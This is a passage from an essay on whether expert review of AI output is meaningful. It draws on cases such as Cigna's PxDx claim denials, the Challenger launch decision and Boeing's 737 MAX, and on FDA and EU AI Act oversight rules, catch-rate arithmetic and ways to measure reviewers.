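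Speed is a greater concern. In a 2015 pilot study, Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues asked five radiologists to read body scans at their normal pace and then about twice as fast. The rate of major misses rose from 10% to 26.6%. The study was very small and did not involve AI, but the increase was large. Delaware Public Media's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026) reports that new "AI-native" radiology practices claim AI makes radiologists more efficient. This could be harmless if the AI saves radiologists typing. If radiologists also spend less time looking at the images, the practices need to measure how many abnormalities the radiologists miss.

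Claim review at the health insurer Cigna is an extreme example of a high workload. In March 2023 ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, reported on a Cigna system called PxDx. It compared the test or procedure on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay, and sorted claims that did not match into batches for a company doctor to deny. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors used it to deny more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that submitting 50 denials took ten seconds and did not involve opening the patients' files.

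Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was simple sorting technology, not AI, and helped it pay doctors faster for common, relatively cheap tests. It also said the review did not deny anyone care because it took place after treatment. Wrongly denying someone surgery is much worse than disputing a $350 blood test they have already had, but patients could still be left with the bill. Whether the software counted as AI also has no bearing on whether a doctor had reviewed the claim. The figures show that the doctors' signatures were almost worthless as evidence of medical judgment, though not how many denials were wrong.

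### When managers overrule engineers

Managers can also keep a qualified reviewer but pressure them to change their answer. On a call on 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. They feared that rubber seals in the boosters would not work properly in the cold, and recommended waiting until the temperature was at least 53°F (about 12°C), as it had been for the coldest previous launch. NASA officials challenged their data, and Thiokol's managers paused the call to talk privately.

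Jerry Mason, a senior manager, then told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and the other managers withdrew the advice. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later said, "I was just totally helpless to do anything about it," according to Create Digital, an Australian engineering magazine. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

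The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident found "a conflict between engineering data and management judgments", and concluded that Thiokol had changed its position to satisfy a major customer. Engineers testified that NASA normally expected them to show that a launch was safe, but that night they felt they had to prove it was unsafe. They could not, because nobody had launched a shuttle in such cold weather. Mason had asked Lund, an engineer, to apply a different standard to the same evidence about the seals.

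Most later accounts relied on the Commission's evidence and its emphasis on poor communication, according to *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre that managed the boosters. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded instead that engineers and managers had gradually come to accept damage to the seals on earlier flights because it had not caused a disaster. If so, giving the engineers the final say that night would probably have saved *Challenger*, but it would not have corrected years of shared misjudgment.

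At Boeing, the pressure was on engineers with legal authority to approve designs. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets manufacturers' employees do some of this work on its behalf. After two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, a committee of the US House of Representatives obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees. In it, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee's 2020 report also found that several of them knew a pilot in a simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a fault in the flight control software later involved in both crashes, and that none of them told the FAA.

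The survey shows that a regulator's authority does not make reviewers independent if their employer still controls their careers. It cannot show that pressure caused the 737 MAX's faults, because it also covered Boeing employees working on other aircraft. Congress responded in 2020 by making it unlawful for supervisors at aircraft makers to interfere with such reviewers. Boeing also changed whom its reviewers report to. An expert panel found in 2024 that this had helped, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and unpaid leave.

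### Rules that keep judgment with professionals

Many American states bar companies owned by people without medical licences from practising medicine or controlling doctors' clinical decisions. Lawyers call this the ban on the corporate practice of medicine. Investors commonly avoid it by setting up a management company, which supplies a medical practice with staff, premises, billing and software for a fee. A doctor owns the practice on paper, but the management company may choose that doctor and keep a contractual right to replace them. State officials have seldom challenged these arrangements.

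Oregon tried to close the gap in June 2025 with Senate Bill 951. The law stops management companies and their owners from holding a majority of the shares in practices they manage, and restricts contracts that let them replace a practice's owner. It also bars them from taking effective control of clinical decisions, for instance by setting clinical staffing levels or how long a doctor may spend with a patient. Companies that already managed practices when the law passed have until January 2029 to comply.

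This is one of the few laws that directly address who controls a reviewer's time. But it exempts hospitals, so it would not stop the hospital in the opening case from setting the radiologist's pace. California passed a similar law in 2025, which the state's attorney general can enforce in court. It bars private equity groups and hedge funds from deciding how many patients a doctor must see in a given time, but most hospitals do not belong to either.

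The American Bar Association's Model Rule 5.4 forbids lawyers to practise in a firm that non-lawyers partly own or, with a few exceptions, to share legal fees with non-lawyers. It also forbids them to let whoever employs or pays them direct their professional judgment. State bars enforce the rule by disciplining lawyers, who could lose their licence. Investors have begun to get around the rule, as they have in medicine, by buying the companies that provide a law firm's technology and administration. The rule also does little to prevent pressure from other lawyers, such as a partner who sets billing targets that leave junior lawyers no time to check an AI draft.

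Arizona abolished its version of the rule in 2021. Non-lawyers can now own law firms there if the state's Supreme Court licenses the business and a designated lawyer is responsible for compliance. The accounting firm KPMG received a licence in 2025. Stanford researchers who studied the reforms in Arizona and Utah in 2022 found no sign of substantial harm to consumers, though they relied partly on complaints, and some people who are harmed don't complain. It is too early to say whether Arizona's firms check AI output more or less carefully than traditional ones.

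California's Senate Bill 1120, which took effect in January 2025, lets insurers use AI to help review claims but prohibits the AI from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may make those decisions, after considering the patient's history and circumstances and the treating provider's recommendation. State regulators can inspect the software and penalise insurers that break the law.

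A doctor who denied a claim in 1.2 seconds could hardly have considered the patient's history, so PxDx-style denials on medical grounds would probably break California's law. However, the law sets no minimum review time or workload limit, so regulators would need the insurer's records to find out how a claim was reviewed. Utah's draft definition of meaningful review is clearer, because it excludes reviewers whose workload prevents proper judgment. California's law also generally does not cover health plans in which the employer pays workers' medical claims itself, because federal law shields those plans from most state insurance rules. About two-thirds of Americans with insurance through work are in such plans.

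A bill in the New York Senate (2026) on insurers' use of AI would require insurers to send additional notices when they refuse a claim. If the notices included how long the reviewing doctor spent on the file, patients could better judge when to appeal.

### What managers can do better

Leaving experts alone can also be dangerous. A public inquiry found that 30 to 35 more babies died after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England from 1991 to 1995 than would have been expected at a typical hospital. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist there, began raising concerns in 1990 and collected figures to support them, but senior colleagues did not act. The hospital's chief executive, John Roylance, believed that managers should not interfere in clinical matters.

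Freidson's ideal of leaving professionals to judge one another would have done little to help those babies. The General Medical Council, which disciplines British doctors, struck off Roylance and the senior surgeon in 1998, but it could discipline Roylance only because he was also a doctor. Regular comparison with other hospitals, which is a job for managers to organise, could have revealed the problem years earlier.

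Procedures can also work better than individual judgment. In 2006, Peter Pronovost and colleagues described a project in which intensive care staff at Michigan hospitals followed a short list of steps when inserting tubes into large veins, and nurses could stop a doctor who skipped one. Within three months, the median rate of bloodstream infections fell from 2.7 to zero per 1,000 days of tube use. The project had no comparison group, so other improvements may explain part of the fall, but letting nurses stop a doctor was a sensible way to make sure people followed the list.

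Managers can also ruin a good procedure by treating it as paperwork. In a 2009 study by Alex Haynes and colleagues, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients after eight hospitals around the world introduced a surgical checklist. But when 101 hospitals in Ontario introduced such checklists, David Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant change in deaths. One plausible reason is that staff ticked the boxes without changing how they worked.

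Individual experts also cannot easily set up reporting systems on their own. American pilots can report mistakes confidentially to a programme run by NASA, and usually avoid penalties for unintentional violations if they report promptly. A similar system for radiologists could reveal that several hospitals' tools were missing the same kind of tumour.

Mammography clinics must already keep records that let inspectors compare abnormal results with later biopsies, according to the National Academies' *Improving Breast Imaging Quality Standards* (2005). Audits based on these records are less suited to Katz's plan because they mainly follow up abnormal results, and the most dangerous mistakes would be among the scans the AI had cleared. In 2026 the American College of Radiology approved a practice standard for imaging AI and described a registry that lets hospitals monitor how their tools perform.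 To judge the reviewers as well, hospitals would have to record what the AI reported, what the radiologist changed and what doctors later found.

The evidence against managerial control is strongest when managers raise workloads without measuring mistakes, or push an expert to change a safety judgment without offering new evidence. Cheaper reviewers can be safe if they train for a narrow task and practise it often. Removing the reviewer might also be safe for some scans, but a hospital can only find out by following up the patients the AI clears.

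Audits, enforceable procedures and protected reporting seem to improve review, provided the people running them can act on what they find. The hospital in the opening case could start by comparing missed tumours on its busiest and quietest shifts. If radiologists missed more on the busy ones, someone other than the radiology budget manager should have the power to slow the pace.

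## What safety arguments assume about expert review, and when the assumption fails

A safety argument is a reasoned case, based on stated assumptions and evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. For AI in professional work, it often assumes that the AI is usually right and that an expert will correct most of its mistakes. A developer may count on radiologists to catch its tool's mistakes without knowing how fast their hospital will expect them to work. The developer can test the AI before selling it, but how the radiologists review its output depends on the hospital, which may change its staffing long after a regulator accepted the argument.

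### Independent review in American device law

American law relies on expert review to decide which medical software needs regulation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical decision support software, which gives doctors information or recommendations about patients, from the legal definition of a medical device. Developers can sell exempt software without the FDA's permission. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on 6 January and replaced on 29 January, explains the four criteria for the exemption:

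1. The software does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgment.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

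The scan-reading tool in the opening case analyses an image, so it is a medical device however carefully the radiologist checks its output. But the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against a tool that turns a radiologist's own written findings into a summary with a suggested diagnosis, if the radiologist is supposed to review, revise and finalise the summary.

To allow independent review, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what the software is for, what data it needs, how they built it and how well it performed in clinical studies. The output should also flag missing or unexpected patient data. A doctor who knows that a laboratory result failed to load can decide whether the software's recommendation still makes sense.

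The FDA does not think software for urgent decisions can meet the independent-review criterion, because doctors are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. It also warns that automation bias gets worse when people have to act quickly. Software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease may therefore escape regulation, while a version that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours does not. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the agency has still not explained which decisions count as time-critical.

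A larger gap is that the criterion covers how the software is meant to be used, not how doctors actually use it. Suppose a developer sells a tool that recommends arthritis treatments, with clear explanations that each take three minutes to read. A clinic then books so many patients that its doctors have 30 seconds for each recommendation. Arthritis is not an emergency, so the software would probably keep its exemption even though the doctors no longer have time for the review that justified it. The FDA says some developers may need to test whether users can understand their software, but a test with unhurried doctors would not reveal this problem.

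### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them during use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. This oversight is meant to reduce risks, including those that remain after other safeguards, so the law depends on reviewers much as a developer's safety argument does. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, reject it and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", as quoted in Blue Note Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*.

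Neither duty applies yet. Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them a few days beforehand. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring, policing and the courts. The courts category covers AI that helps judges, so a lawyer's drafting tool would probably fall outside it.
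- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices.

The amendment also weakened a separate duty that applies to AI systems generally. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to support staff in learning enough.

Article 26 reflects working conditions better than the American criterion, because it applies to the hospital as well as the software. But it does not mention time, although a court might decide that "support" includes it. Nor does it require overseers to be independent of the managers who benefit from quick approvals.

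### Five conditions to test

Anyone making a safety argument should first state what they expect the reviewer to do. Gaube and colleagues distinguish handover, in which a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits, from error detection, in which a person notices that an output is wrong. Handover is easier to arrange if the AI can recognise a difficult case and stop. Error detection has to work even when the AI gives no sign of a problem, as with the draft that missed the tumour.

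Error detection depends on five conditions. Managers can break any of them without changing the software or removing the reviewer's name from the report.

| Condition | Change that would break it | Evidence of the break |
|---|---|---|
| **Skill:** the reviewer can recognise the error | The hospital hires less qualified reviewers or ends practice without AI | Low scores on old cases with known answers and no AI help |
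| **Information:** the reviewer can see the relevant data and knows the tool's weaknesses | The hospital buys a tool with little documentation, or shows reviewers only a risk score | Reviewers catch errors when given the full file but miss them on the usual screen |
| **Time:** the reviewer can examine each output properly | Managers raise the daily quota | More misses on busy shifts, or approvals too fast for anyone to have read the case |
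| **Authority to refuse:** the reviewer's rejection takes effect | Managers must approve each rejection, or they count rejections against the reviewer | Managers often reverse rejections, or staff report concerns in a confidential survey that they never recorded |
| **Independence:** the reviewer gains nothing from approving | Managers tie bonuses or contracts to output or savings | Outside reviewers reject many more outputs from the same set of cases |

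A review must pass all five tests, because even a skilled, independent radiologist with plenty of time cannot correct an error in data that the software never displays.

American hospitals are about to lose one source of information about their predictive tools. Since January 2025, certified health record software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give users 31 pieces of information about that tool. These include who paid for it, what data it learned from, how its developers tested it and how well it performs. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that a federal rule, HTI-5, will end this requirement on 28 December 2026. The rule also ends developers' duty to manage the tools' risks. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that this duty included monitoring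 for drift, a change in a tool's performance over time.

The federal office that certifies the software argued that clinicians rarely opened these disclosures while treating patients, and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. The government expects the whole rule, which also removes many unrelated requirements, to save $1.55 billion. The office is probably right about clinicians, but a large majority of public comments opposed the change. Some pointed out that the disclosures were mainly useful to the hospital staff who buy tools and monitor their safety. Those staff could compare a developer's promises with how the tool later performed.

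Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, though this may be harder for a small clinic than for a large hospital chain. The FDA also recommends similar disclosures for developers seeking the decision-support exemption, so some will have a reason to continue them. But its guidance is not binding, and the agency does not normally examine exempt software before sale. Anyone whose safety argument relies on a doctor's independent review should therefore state who will give the doctor this information after December.

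### How a low catch rate changes the result

If all five conditions hold, the catch rate should be high. The share of outputs that are still wrong after review is

residual error = AI error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose a developer assumes in its safety argument that the AI is wrong 1% of the time and that reviewers catch 90% of its errors. The error rate after review would then be 1% × 0.1, or 0.1%. If reviewers catch only 40%, it would be 1% × 0.6, or 0.6%, six times as high. A hospital network that issues 500,000 reports a year would send out 3,000 wrong ones instead of 500. A radiologist would sign every report in either case, so the signatures would not reveal the difference.

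A 40% catch rate is in the middle of the range from the planted-error experiments, where doctors caught about 20% to 60% of errors. At that rate, the developer would have to cut the AI's own error rate to about 0.17% to bring the error rate after review back to 0.1%. The formula also leaves out any correct outputs that reviewers change to wrong ones, which would make the true error rate higher.

Adding a second reviewer may reduce errors less than expected. If two reviewers each catch 90% of errors and their misses are unrelated, they would together miss only 1% of them. But two radiologists who see the same AI draft are likely to miss some of the same tumours.

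### Measuring the review

Airports already measure how well people do a similar job. Software called threat image projection adds pictures of guns, knives or bombs to X-ray images of real passengers' bags. If a screener spots the fake weapon, the software reveals that it was a test. Otherwise it records a miss. The airport can then measure each screener's miss rate without anyone carrying a weapon through security.

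Hospitals could do this safely with old scans, but law firms and engineering practices would need a reliable way to remove a planted error before a brief or design left the office.

Even a small test would expose a serious problem. If a hospital planted 20 errors, a radiologist with a 90% catch rate would find about 18 of them, and one with a 40% catch rate about eight. Detecting the same difference by rereading finished reports would take much more work, because 1,000 reports would contain about one missed error from the first radiologist and six from the second. Confirming a high catch rate takes a larger test. If a department caught 90 of 100 planted errors, its true rate could plausibly be between about 82% and 95%.

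Planting errors too often can make reviewers look better than they are. In a 2005 laboratory experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images, similar to luggage X-rays, for tools. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A hospital should therefore spread its planted errors over several months so that they stay rare. It should also update them with errors from real cases, because reviewers may do well on the mistakes testers think of and badly on others.

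Logging overrides takes less work than planting errors, and the log can sometimes disprove a safety argument on its own. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time and reviewers catch 90% of its errors, they must change at least 0.9% of its outputs. A department that changes only 0.2% is catching at most 20% of the errors, unless the AI is more accurate than its developer claims. A high override rate is less conclusive, since reviewers may be correcting trivial details or making correct outputs wrong.

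Companies in Medicare's WISeR pilot use AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in six states. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, according to Nonalgorithmic. The clinicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not, or about 58%. These overrides are a good sign that the clinicians had real authority, particularly because the companies are paid partly from the savings on denials. The figures do not show whether the remaining denials were correct. The public learned of them only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the pilot's records.

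Limits on volume directly protect reviewers' time. In the 1980s, news reports that overworked laboratory staff were missing cervical cancers led Congress to tighten the rules for reading smear tests. Federal rules now allow a technician to examine no more than 100 slides by eye in 24 hours, and laboratories must set a personal limit for each technician based on performance. Laboratories must also recheck at least 10% of the cases that technicians read as normal. The same recheck would be useful for AI drafts that report no abnormality. But a limit does not show that the technician examined each slide carefully, and employers may treat the maximum as a target, so limits work best when the employer also measures the catch rate.

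### Who should do the measuring

A hospital that measures its own reviewers has a financial interest in a good result. AI companies have the same problem when they assess their own safety, and Anthropic has tried to reduce it by giving outside evaluators access to the company. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. It cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

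In May, METR (2026) had already published an external review of Anthropic's safety arguments about catastrophic risks from AI that automates research. METR released both the original review and an updated version, with an appendix on the differences. This is a useful practice for any outside reviewer because readers can see what changed.

The October arrangement gives METR's staff much better information than most outside reviewers get, and they can publish criticism because Anthropic has no veto. Their independence is less secure than a bank examiner's, because a bank cannot legally send its examiners away, whereas METR presumably needs Anthropic's continued consent. Readers also cannot see what a redaction removed, so they have to trust METR to object if one goes too far. METR evaluates the company's models and safety claims, not each answer a model gives, so its review can check a safety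 argument but cannot replace the radiologist.

A hospital could offer similar terms to a few outside radiologists. They would have access to its scans, software logs and staffing records, and could publish the catch rate they found. The hospital could remove details that identify patients, but could not stop the radiologists from publishing an embarrassing result.

### When a strong AI might not need a reviewer

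Supporters of autonomous AI think regulators could avoid all this effort by approving good systems and monitoring their results.

Baum and colleagues want deployers to set an AI agent's rules in advance and inspect its work afterwards. They give the example of an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. Approving each reply would use up most of the time the agent was supposed to save her, but if she looked only at overall patterns, she might not notice that it had revealed a colleague's unpublished work. They acknowledge that their own approach can also fail, because the rules may leave something out, the developer may translate them badly into software, the agent may not follow them, or the inspection may miss the problem.

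Measuring how many errors expert reviewers catch could strengthen the case for using AI without review. If an AI is wrong 1% of the time and reviewers catch 40% of its errors, 0.6% of its outputs are still wrong after review. An unreviewed AI that is wrong 0.5% of the time is safer, provided the errors are equally serious. A hospital that assumed reviewers catch 90% of errors would choose the reviewed AI, even though it is less safe.

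Removing the reviewer would still require a safety argument of its own, with evidence on at least four points:

- **The comparison.** The AI alone must do at least as well as the AI with reviewers who work under normal conditions. The test should use similar patients and count serious errors separately.
- **The cases it clears.** Someone must follow up a random sample of these.
- **The delay.** The developer must estimate how many people a new fault could harm before anyone notices it.
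- **The power to stop.** A named person must be able to switch the system off, with enough staff ready to take over the work.

The delay is a particular problem for slow diseases. Suppose a software update raises the error rate from 0.1% to 0.6% in a network that reads 500,000 scans a year, adding 2,500 wrong reports a year. If missed tumours come to light after fourteen months, as in the opening case, about 2,900 extra wrong reports will have gone out by the time doctors find the first ones. The network might catch the fault within a day by running the updated software on old scans with known diagnoses, but only if those scans include the kind of tumour the software now misses.

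Monitoring outcomes works best when mistakes appear quickly and people can correct them. An opposing lawyer may find a fake citation within days, and the court can disregard it. Monitoring works badly for structural engineering, because a building may stand for decades before a storm or a crowd puts the full design load on a weak connection. The Hyatt Regency had been open for about a year when its walkways fell. The calculation has to be checked before construction, although a separately developed program might eventually do that better than an engineer.
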